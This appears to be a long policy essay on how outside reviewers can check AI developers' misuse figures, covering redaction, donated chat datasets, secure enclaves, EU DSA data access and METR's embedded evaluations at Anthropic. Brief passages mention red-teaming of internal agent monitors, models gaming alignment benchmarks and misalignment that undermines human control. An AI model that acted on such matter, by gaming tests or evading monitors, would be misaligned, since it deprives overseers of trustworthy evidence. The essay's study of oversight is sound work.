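A reviewer's own software could also identify someone by accident. Ko and colleagues gave models two small tables with one person in common and asked an ordinary business question. Claude 4.5 linked the person's two records in 70% to 80% of cases without being asked to. A privacy instruction reduced this to 7%. But Wen and Li found that such instructions limit what a model reports more than what it looks up. In 37% of the cases where a model followed the instruction and named nobody, its searches had already returned the person's name. A reviewer who kept the search logs would then have the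 name, even though the report left it out.

OpenAI already accepts some of this risk for product development. Cox (2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’*) reported from leaked documents that people read ChatGPT prompts to help improve the company's models, and that the prompts can include sensitive personal information. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), these readers are outside contractors who see anonymized chats, and OpenAI acknowledges that some sensitive details may remain. OpenAI might still have a legal reason to refuse the same text to a few safety reviewers, since contractors act on its instructions and independent reviewers don't, but it would be harder to argue that no outsider can ever read such text.

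### What redaction takes from the reviewer

The most obvious loss is the link between conversations. If every conversation in the running example gets its own code, a reviewer reading the 240 confirmed cases can't tell whether they came from 240 people or from 12 people who each came back repeatedly. A campaign spread over many accounts would look like unrelated questions. Investigators usually connect accounts through payment details, IP addresses or devices, and a developer is likely to remove that information first.

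Codes can preserve these links, but longer records are easier to trace. Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' comments about films into two sets and tried to match them. When tuned so that 90% of its matches were correct, their method found 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both sets and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A reasonable compromise is to give most reviewers separate conversations and link an account's conversations only if it is already under suspicion.

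Redaction can also hide why the user was asking. A question about a fatal dose is more worrying from someone who has just complained about a named relative than from a hospital pharmacist, but the two look alike once the job and the name are removed. False details can be worse than blanks, because they may make a plausible reason look suspicious, or the reverse, without the reviewer noticing. Labels such as "[hospital]" and "[family member]" preserve more of the meaning than asterisks.

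Technical detail is the hardest to preserve. Software that masks place names may delete "Marburg", which is the name of both a German city and a deadly virus. A model that paraphrases an answer may replace an exact temperature with "heat gently", making a dangerous answer look harmless. The model may also refuse to process the worst material. Lermen and colleagues had to drop 83 users from one experiment because the summarizing model objected to inappropriate content. A reviewer looking for misuse would want to see that sort of text. But specialist vocabulary also allowed Li's agent to find the scientists' papers, so a developer can't always remove the identifying words and keep the dangerous ones.

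Researchers have measured how much usefulness text loses when it is anonymized, but mostly for purposes other than outside review. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) tested five levels of anonymization. With every model tested, stricter levels let attackers infer less about the writer but gradually made the text less useful. *Anonymous-by-Construction* checked whether altered text kept its sentiment and topic, and whether it still supported correct answers to questions about 50 conversations. Xin and colleagues checked coherence and the mix of topics. A conversation could pass all of these checks even if anonymization removed the number that made it dangerous.

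A developer could measure this loss by having authorized staff label several hundred conversations as harmful or harmless and different staff label the redacted versions. If it published how often the labels differed, the reviewer could adjust for harmful conversations that look harmless once redacted, just as they would for those a reader overlooks.

The reviewer also has reason to want such a test because the developer does the redacting. OpenAI proposed using its own custom tool to redact the 20 million ChatGPT logs in the newspapers' copyright case, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. In July 2026 the newspapers asked for sanctions. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accused OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and concealing its ability to search for their content. They also allege that OpenAI made the data it handed over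 unfit for analysis, according to Darth Sahara's *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик* (2026).

These are one side's accusations, but a safety reviewer could end up in a similar dispute with no judge to settle it. From redacted text alone, it's hard to tell careful privacy protection from the removal of awkward evidence. To check, the reviewer could write some harmful conversations, have the developer run them through the same redaction tool, and see what it removes.

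### Public and donated conversations

A reviewer can avoid the developer's redaction by using conversations that people have agreed to share. WildChat is the largest collection discussed here. Its users talked to a chatbot that a third party ran on OpenAI's models, and they knew in advance that others would see their conversations. One version has 4.8 million conversations, more than the 3 million clean readings that the weapons claim requires.

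But the collection isn't a sample of any developer's whole traffic. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) found in *Bowling with ChatGPT* that nearly 95% of the collection's 2.6 million users had only one conversation, and that the average conversation had 1.7 exchanges. They also warn that people may behave differently when they know they are being recorded. Another collection, ShareGPT, contains only conversations that users chose to share.

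Karnam and colleagues built a more natural collection by asking people to request their own ChatGPT histories under European law and donate them. Three hundred people gave 138,231 conversations, with an average of six exchanges each. This collection is much better for checking how a model behaves in long, ordinary sessions, but it's far too small to test the weapons claim.

Karnam and colleagues paid $5 for each conversation history, which held an average of 461 conversations. At that rate, a reviewer could collect 3 million conversations from about 6,500 donors for roughly $33,000, plus the cost of running the study. A sample that size still wouldn't test the claim, because someone trying to build a weapon is unlikely to share conversations that show it.

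Many ordinary users are missing too. Karnam and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Only 4 of their 300 donors were 65 or older. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports that 767 of 2,884 participants, also recruited on Prolific, finished and donated their histories. The collection that Zaman and Garimella used is geographically broader, covering four countries. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports that it contains 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people recruited through a similar site. None of these collections was designed to cover businesses that use a model through an API.

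Willingness to donate can also depend on what is being studied. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared 237 people who donated their conversations with Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, with participants who didn't. Donors were more likely to be single, had used the chatbot longer and told it more about themselves. People with higher well-being were less likely to donate. The researchers adjusted for these differences statistically. A reviewer who ignored them could overestimate how often companion chatbots talk to people in distress.

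Donated text may also lack the settings that shaped the answers. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) used 553 donated companion chats, of which 145 remained after the researchers removed detached role-play and very short exchanges. The transcripts didn't record how users or platforms had configured the characters. If a character encouraged self-harm, a reviewer couldn't tell whether the model did this by default or because a user had set it up that way.

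These collections are more useful for testing tools than for testing the weapons claim. A reviewer could run a developer's classifier over WildChat and read everything it flagged, which would give a good idea of its false alarms without opening any private logs. The reviewer could also redact those public conversations with the developer's tool, mix in invented harmful ones, and count how many verdicts changed.

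## Secure environments where reviewers run their own analyses

A reviewer needs access to private conversations to test the weapons claim. A developer can keep those conversations on its own servers and run the reviewer's analysis there, in a secure processing environment. This is a controlled room or computer system where a reviewer can analyse data but can't take it away. The reviewer chooses the questions and the method, which isn't possible with published totals, and leaves with only the results.

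### From a question to an approved result

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the procedure in detail. In 2024 the non-profit OpenMined tested it with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. They used PySyft, OpenMined's free software for analyzing data that the analyst cannot see.

The same steps could work for conversation logs. The developer first prepares mock data in the same format as the real logs. The reviewer uses the mock data to write and debug code, then submits the code with rules on which data it may use, when it may run and who receives the result. People on both sides read and approve the code. The code then runs on the real logs, the agreed person receives the result, and the software deletes whatever remains in the environment.

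When the data are users' conversations, somebody should also check each result for personal information before it leaves the secure environment. The checker would look for counts that cover very few people, quoted text, and anything that could identify an account. A table of 20 counts takes minutes to check, but a hundred written explanations of why a conversation looked dangerous take far longer, because any of them could mention a user's employer or illness. A classifier that the reviewer trained on the logs and wants to take away is even harder to check, because its parameters may contain pieces of the training text in a form nobody can read.

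Running code on conversations still counts as processing under the GDPR, but it intrudes less on privacy if no person reads them, so the analysis is easier to defend as proportionate.

### Whom the reviewer has to trust

Secure environments differ in how much the reviewer sees and in who could tamper with the analysis.

| Arrangement | How the reviewer works | Whom the reviewer must trust | Main risk to users' privacy |
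|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised data room | At an offline computer, with a member of staff present | The operator, to load all the data and leave the software alone | The reviewer remembers what they read |
| Remote workspace | On screen from elsewhere, with downloads blocked | The operator, as in a data room | The reviewer photographs the screen or shares a login |
| Hardware-protected enclave | By submitting approved code, usually without seeing the data | The chip makers, the service that verifies the enclave, and whoever supplies the data | The approved code reveals more than anyone expected |

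If the developer operates the data room or workspace, it also controls the software. A reviewer who asks for a count and gets 240 has no proof that the software counted every match, though they can check some records by hand. A university could operate the workspace instead, but then the developer has to trust the university with its logs.

An enclave is a protected area of a computer whose contents the rest of the machine cannot read. When it starts, a key built into the hardware signs a record of each layer of software, from the most basic up to the application. An outside service checks this record in a step called attestation, and both sides can compare the record with the software they approved. Microsoft and NVIDIA provided this service in OpenMined's test. According to Trask and colleagues, both sides can therefore avoid having to trust the cloud company or the account holder, so an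 enclave could even run on the developer's own servers.

Reviewers still have to trust the hardware. Researchers have broken earlier enclaves by deliberately causing faults and by using side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as how long a computation takes. A developer that owns the machines would have more opportunity than most to exploit such a flaw. Attestation also covers only the software, so a reviewer can confirm that the approved code ran on the data supplied to it, but not that the developer supplied all of the data.

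### Enclave tests with Anthropic and Google

In the 2024 test, GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows from a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential questions. With everyone on one call, preparing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that was computer time, spent moving the material, running the code and returning the result.

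People therefore spent about 27 minutes agreeing on one very small computation. If a review of conversation logs needed 100 analyses and each took as long to approve, the meetings would take about 45 hours in total. Faster chips wouldn't shorten the meetings, but standard approved templates might.

In August 2026, AVERI (an AI auditing institute) and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI used unreleased prompts from the benchmark maker MLCommons, and the Singapore institute used its own. The evaluators couldn't see the model's weights (its learned parameters), and Google couldn't see the prompts or the answers. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, explain that the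 enclave ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators relied on the attestation to keep Google out.

This is progress since GPT-2 and five rows of data, but both tests ran evaluators' prompts through a model rather than analyzing users' conversations. A project by the research group EleutherAI came closer to log analysis because it used PySyft to investigate private text, in this case a language model's non-public training data. Scale is also an open problem. Reading 300 million conversations would probably take many enclaves working together, and Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between chips in such a cluster could leak information.

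### A second classifier for the running example

Suppose the reviewer brings a classifier that the developer did not help build and runs it on all 300 million conversations. It flags 30,000 of them, or 1 in 10,000, including 200 of the 240 cases that the developer has already confirmed. The other 29,800 could be false alarms or misuse that the developer missed, and someone has to read some of them to find out.

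The reviewer reads a random 2,000 of the 29,800 conversations inside the workspace and finds 10 harmful ones. Scaled up, that implies about 149 missed cases, with a 95% range of roughly 70 to 275. Adding even the low end of that range to the 240 known cases gives 310, so the claim of at most 300 is very probably false. The reviewer read 200 conversations for each harmful one found, whereas finding one of the 149 in a random sample of all traffic would take reading about 2 million.

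Confirming the claim is much harder than refuting it. If all 2,000 conversations are harmless, the rule of three puts the missed cases among the 29,800 at no more than about 45, and the total at no more than about 285. The claim could still be false if more than 15 other cases got past both classifiers, and nobody has looked for those.

The result also depends on who reads the 2,000. If the developer's staff read them, no outsider sees a conversation, but the reviewer has to accept the staff's judgment about which ones are harmful. A spot check would help little. If the staff wrongly cleared all 10, a reviewer who read a random 100 of the 2,000 would have about a 60% chance of seeing none of them. If the reviewer reads all 2,000, the legal conditions for sharing transcripts apply, though to far fewer people than in a random search.

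The reviewer may want to keep the classifier secret so that the developer can't train its own systems to satisfy it. An enclave allows this, because both sides can approve the code without the reviewer revealing the classifier's weights. But the developer can't tell what the classifier detects. Someone could train a classifier to flag only conversations that mention a particular journalist's unpublished story, and even the total number of flagged conversations would reveal whether the journalist had used the service.

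### Data that never reach the environment

The classifier runs only on the conversations the developer loads, and the developer could leave some out, on purpose or by accident. Anthropic's search agent, for example, accidentally missed a batch of test runs.

A reviewer can test whether the environment is missing data by planting conversations. During the quarter, the reviewer holds 300 harmless conversations with the model, each containing an unusual phrase, through the app, the website, the API and the cloud providers. The reviewer then searches the environment for those phrases. If all 300 turn up, less than about 1% of the traffic on those routes is likely to be missing. This test would not reveal a route that the reviewer didn't know about, such as the platforms where Anthropic's contractors worked. A dishonest developer might also recognize the reviewer's accounts and deliberately include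 their conversations.

The developer has no text to load for business customers with zero retention. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) lists federated learning among the techniques that OpenMined's software draws on. Federated learning sends computations to data held in several places instead of gathering the data in one. A reviewer could in principle send the same counting code to each customer, such as a bank or hospital, and add up the results. Every customer would have to agree and provide an environment to run the code, and those with something to hide would be most likely to refuse.

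### Checked results and repeated questions

A developer has good reason to check results before they leave the secure environment, because it is answerable to its users for any leak. But checking also lets the developer see an embarrassing result before the reviewer can publish it, and block it by calling it a privacy risk.

The company and the reviewer can reduce this problem by writing the rules before the analysis starts and having software apply them. Someone outside the company can decide disputed cases, and the reviewer can keep the right to publish how many results the checker refused and under which rule. The rules need some thought, because a minimum group size of 50 would block the most important number in the running example, the 10 harmful conversations among the 2,000. An exception for bare counts of confirmed misuse would release that number without describing anyone.

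Results that are harmless alone can also expose private information when combined. Suppose Claire, the invented hospital technician in Lyon who asked how long a toxin sample lasts in a freezer, also mentioned her supervisor, Moreau. A reviewer asks how many users in Lyon discussed storing toxins, and the answer is 61. When the reviewer excludes anyone who mentioned a supervisor called Moreau, the answer is 60. Both counts are above a minimum of 50, but the difference shows that one person in Lyon with a supervisor called Moreau discussed storing toxins. The reviewer might do this accidentally while refining a question.

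Adding random noise to each answer, as in differential privacy, helps only if somebody limits the number of questions. A reviewer who asks the same question 100 times at an epsilon of 0.1, with fresh noise each time, can average the answers and cut the noise to a tenth. The combined epsilon is then 10, which guarantees very little. Software can return a stored answer when someone repeats a question, but rewording the question slightly might get around that.

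The usual remedy is a privacy budget, a cap on the combined epsilon for the whole study. But a budget discourages good reviewing, because a reviewer who gets a surprising answer ought to ask several more questions about it. A remote workspace avoids some of this conflict because the reviewer can ask anything inside it, and the cap applies only to the results that leave. However, the reviewer sees exact figures, and perhaps conversations. The checker also needs a record of every result anyone has taken from the same data, since two reviewers could subtract one study's figures from the other's.

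### A legal right to apply

In all these arrangements, the developer decides whether to let a reviewer in. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives part of that decision to regulators. It applies to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large because they have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40, vetted researchers can request non-public data from these companies to study systemic risks in the EU or to assess what the companies do about them. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure and has been in force since 29 October 2025.

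Researchers apply through an online portal to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that supervises compliance with the Act. They can apply to the coordinator in their own country or the one in the country where the company has its EU base, but only the company's coordinator can approve the request. Each applicant must show that they belong to a research organization and are independent of commercial interests relevant to the project. They must also disclose their funding, explain why they need the data and how they will protect it, and commit to publishing the results free of charge.

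The coordinator has 80 working days, or about 16 weeks, to decide, and can extend this in justified cases. If it approves, it sends the company a reasoned request, which specifies the data, the dates and the method of access. The company may have to send the data to the researchers or provide them in a secure processing environment, which either the company or a third party can run. The coordinator makes this choice case by case. If it requires a secure environment, the operator must document that:

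- its access conditions minimize unauthorized reading, copying or removal of data
- each researcher has an individual login and can reach only the approved data
- it keeps logs of access that someone can audit
- it provides enough computing power for the project

A company can't add its own conditions on how researchers process personal data, or forbid standard analytical tools that the research needs, unless the reasoned request allows it. A coordinator could therefore write the rules for checking results into the request, which would stop the company from tightening them later. The coordinator would have to do this on its own initiative, because the operator's listed duties don't include having an independent person check the results.

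A company can ask for an amendment if it doesn't have the data or if access would create a significant vulnerability. Commercial concerns can justify a more secure method of access but not an automatic refusal. If the company disagrees with the coordinator's answer, it has 5 working days to propose mediation. The two sides then have 20 working days to appoint a mediator and begin, and up to 40 more to finish, so the whole process could add 13 weeks. The company pays for the mediation, and the coordinator may decline to take part. The law firm Matheson says that in Ireland, where many of the companies have their EU base, a company that thinks a researcher isn't entitled to any data may also need to appeal under broadcasting law.

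This procedure removes two of the main legal obstacles to a voluntary review. A reasoned request gives the company a legal obligation to rely on, so it doesn't have to argue that its interests outweigh its users'. The regulation also meets the GDPR's condition for sharing sensitive data on grounds of substantial public interest. Researchers still need their own legal basis for using the data.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

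On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. Researchers will then be able to apply for ChatGPT's non-public data under Article 40 of the Act.

It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT researchers can ask about. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but that many conversations never involve a web search. They compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its private messages. They also see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. If OpenAI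 succeeded in resisting that reading, a researcher might get the searches about nerve agents but not the conversations in which ChatGPT answered without searching the web.

The subject of a review would be easier to justify. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) lists systemic risks that include harm to public security, which could cover help with weapons, and serious harm to mental well-being. A vetted researcher might therefore ask to run an independent detector over the traffic behind OpenAI's figures on users in distress and publish the error rates that OpenAI left out.

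The Act suits academics better than professional auditors. A firm paid by AI developers would struggle to declare itself independent of commercial interests. The requirement to publish results is also a problem when they include working methods for getting past a weapons filter. The designation applies to ChatGPT, so researchers have no obvious route to businesses' conversations with OpenAI's models through the API.

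### The first year of applications

*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes the authors' own failed application for TikTok data. With a colleague, they requested data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election, including posts that users had reported and TikTok's internal moderation guidelines. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator refused the application on 19 February 2026, finding fault on five of seven points, including that they had not adequately justified the data and time periods or shown that they could keep the data secure.

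The team had not proved that its members were researchers, although they work full time at Dutch universities, because their documents weren't in an official language of the Irish authority. They had applied through the Dutch coordinator and expected Dutch law to apply, but the coordinator's assessment was only an opinion, and Irish law governed the decision. The team had relevant experience, since two members had taken part in a pilot on Article 40. They now advise researchers to treat an application as a legal proceeding and to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

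Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarizes a talk on 16 September in which Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said that no coordinator had yet approved a request for access to non-public data. Earlier that month, Vermeulen and Lemoine had written that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch was already using such access to study Google's AI summaries. But AlgorithmWatch's press release only announces a request, so Weller's account seems more likely to be right.

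Part of the difficulty is knowing what data to ask for. Companies must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Weller called the existing ones underdeveloped and superficial. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither the Act nor the delegated regulation defines "data", and argues that platforms use this lack of a definition to offer only aggregated, anonymized and predefined datasets. An AI developer could likewise offer only a table of totals to a researcher who had asked to run a classifier on conversations.

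The delay is a particular problem for research on misuse. Sixteen weeks for a decision and 13 for mediation add up to more than six months. By then the conversations that prompted the application may be gone, since someone who got help with a weapon has an especially strong reason to delete the chat. OpenAI could then truthfully say it no longer has the data, which is a valid ground for amending the request. Researchers could instead ask for conversations that occur after approval, but OpenAI would have to set them aside as they arrive, and it's uncertain whether a coordinator could require that.

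## Inspection on company premises

A reviewer who works on a company's premises can ask an engineer what records exist, look at some of them the same day and then decide what to ask for next, while the records stay on the company's machines. Researchers who apply under the Digital Services Act must instead specify the data they want months before they see any.

### Following a figure back to its records

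Suppose the developer in the running example lets a reviewer into its offices to check its count of 240 confirmed cases of weapons help. The reviewer can draw 30 cases at random and, for each one, look up the classifier's flag, the staff member's decision and the action taken against the account. If 12 of the 240 don't belong in the count, perhaps because staff entered some conversations twice, the sample has about an 81% chance of including at least one of them.

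That check only finds cases that the developer shouldn't have counted. A developer that claims misuse is rare is more likely to have left cases out, so the reviewer should also start from the flags and work forwards. Suppose staff dismissed 5,000 flags as false alarms, and the reviewer sees in the log that they closed 400 of those in under ten seconds. When the reviewer asks why, a staff member explains that 350 came from a pesticide maker whose ordinary questions always set off the classifier. The reviewer reads the other 50, plus a few of the 350 in case somebody there was asking about something else. Outsiders couldn't have requested those 50 conversations in advance, because they didn't know that the log recorded closing times.

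A reviewer on site can also look for traffic that the safeguards never covered. The Next Web described such a gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms. The classifier's records didn't show it, but records of computing use might have. A reviewer could use records of computing use to list every service that calls a model, then compare that list with the services the classifier covers.

Access to working systems also allows live tests, and METR's *Updates* lists two. In March 2026 METR reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. Both exercises tested systems that monitor the companies' own agents, but a reviewer could test the handling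 of public misuse in much the same way. A reviewer inside the company who submits an invented weapons request can see whether a flag appeared, who opened it and what they decided, while an outsider learns only whether the model answers.

### Anthropic's terms for METR

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. They would check whether it followed its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work on this basis. Anthropic explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. Its solution is to let evaluators see this information and publish their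 evidence and reasoned conclusions.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, and can use internal tools with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Under the reported terms, Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's conclusions. It can require redactions, but only for kinds of sensitive information fixed in advance, and it decides whether a passage qualifies. METR could therefore announce that a safety claim is wrong, but Anthropic might be able to remove the evidence that would persuade a sceptical reader.

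Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. Several evaluators may be needed just to cover the range of subjects. For example, SecureBio's staff are probably better able than METR's to judge whether an answer about a toxin was dangerous. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, warning that access is not enough without suitable expertise and that inconsistent methods make evaluators' results hard to compare.

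### Whether evaluators can read users' conversations

EconoTimes' account of the terms doesn't mention users' conversations, so it leaves open whether the six METR employees can read them. Access like an employee's would probably include few conversations, because only a small group of approved staff at Anthropic can open flagged ones. If the risk assessment teams don't have that approval, evaluators with access similar to theirs won't have it either.

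Anthropic could add evaluators to the approved group. In Europe, viewing a conversation counts as processing it, so Anthropic would then have to treat evaluators like any other recipient of personal data and list them by name or category in its privacy notice, even if they worked on its premises.

Without reading conversations, evaluators can compare request counts across routes, check how quickly staff handled flags, and ask the people who made the decisions to explain them, but they can't measure how many harmful conversations the classifier missed. A sensible compromise would be to let evaluators see the decision log freely but open a conversation only for a stated reason, such as a suspiciously fast dismissal. The system could record each access and the reason for it, and someone else could later check whether the evaluators had read more than they needed. To estimate how many harmful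 conversations the classifier missed, evaluators would have to open a random sample and give that as their reason.

### Reviews from documents

METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic relied on documents and answers from staff. For its October 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, METR received internal materials and written answers, and interviewed key employees. In March 2026, METR reviewed the unredacted version of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and judged the redactions against four criteria (METR, 2026). According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had also seen a draft of Anthropic's internal review of that report and received responses to more than two dozen questions.

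Outside reviewers can catch mistakes by reading documents carefully. In its May 2026 review, METR pointed out that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey counted one missing answer as a "no". It also criticized the survey's size, framing and coarse answer options. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the report's evidence. Its own tests of the model helped persuade it. If METR had been working on company premises, it could also have asked the employee who hadn't answered the survey question.

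On 20 October 2026 METR published a review of a more difficult section of Anthropic's August Risk Report. The section covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, the danger that a model with important responsibilities pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from such misalignment from very low in February to low.

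Claims about misalignment are hard to settle from a company's report. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. She adds that models may do well on alignment benchmarks only because training taught them to game the tests.

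The company also chooses which failures to write up, so a reader of the report can't tell whether five examples are the only failures or the worst of five hundred. An evaluator with access to the monitoring records could check by drawing a random sample.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The assessment is about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, so it doesn't test a claim about users, but it is the best public example of what outsiders can learn from a long stay at an AI developer.

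Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff working at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, mostly before the October announcement. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them.

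In its public Risk Report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the less cautious private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

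The public wording was defensible, but it hid how close the estimate was to the line. Similarly, a developer whose best estimate was 295 harmful conversations, with a wide margin of error, could tell the public that the number was below 300. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

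METR could have noticed the difference between the two versions off the premises, since Anthropic could have emailed it the private report. But METR needed underlying data to redo the calculations. Its main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. On that index, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR made other reasonable choices in the analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

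Including other developers' models lowered the figure from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations: the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than others do. Someone who received only the 1.9 figure could not have known how much it depended on the choice of models. A total from a system like Clio has the same weakness, but a reviewer who can rerun the system with different categories or a different prompt can see how much the total changes.

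### What Anthropic removed from the published assessment

METR confirms that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk in the November assessment, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, a broader scope than the predefined categories that EconoTimes describes for the embedded team.

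Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". User privacy wasn't part of that explanation.

METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, which shows readers where the gaps are. But METR says some redactions are hard to describe without giving away what Anthropic asked it to remove. It also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the loss more serious, because another expert might have read it differently.

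Deep access doesn't always lead to redactions on this scale. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR stated that, except where noted, no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. After METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, Lucas Sato listed three things METR had redacted, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said none of them affected the conclusions. The November assessment dealt with how quickly a company was improving its products and why, information that competitors would particularly want.

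On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for METR's full assessment by 4 December. According to Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*, Anthropic could instead justify each redaction. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to provide the unredacted assessment or the missing information. White gave one general reason for all the redactions, commercial sensitivity, and conceded, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

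Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day that commercial sensitivity justifies not publishing the material, but not withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne's distinction seems right in principle, and Anthropic had already accepted it when it showed METR the material. Anthropic could reasonably worry that a parliamentary committee is more likely to leak than six people using company laptops. It could address that worry by letting a few members or their advisers read the assessment at its London office.

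A published review of deployment data would probably need redactions for both privacy and commercial reasons. If the evaluator labelled each redaction with its reason, readers could see how much the company had removed for privacy and how much for commercial reasons.

### Gyges on METR's independence

A month before Anthropic announced the arrangement, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR isn't independent, doesn't have enough staff, and has only such authority over Anthropic as Anthropic can revoke. Gyges thinks that presenting METR as a real check is suspicious enough to look like an attempt to evade oversight.

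Part of the evidence about independence is METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

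Money seems to be less of a problem. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens (the units in which developers charge for model use), which METR used mostly for data analysis. METR says AI companies have also given it access and tokens for its evaluations, research and engineering. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it could presumably afford to buy tokens, though it can't buy access. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally, but an embedded team depends on its host for nearly everything it sees.

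METR's published work is some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly. In May it said that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and in November it said that Anthropic might already have crossed a warning threshold. But in both reviews METR also agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low or very low. That could be because Anthropic was right or because METR's staff share many assumptions with the people they review, and outsiders who can't see the evidence have trouble telling which.

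Gyges is right about staffing if the job is to find rare misuse. The November assessment took roughly 1,100 working hours. That is enough time to read 66,000 conversations at a minute each. Even if none of them contained weapons help, there could still be about 13,600 harmful conversations in the running example's quarter. Six full-time evaluators would need more than four years to read the 3 million that the claim requires. A small team can do much better at tracing records, where most of the time goes into understanding how the company works.

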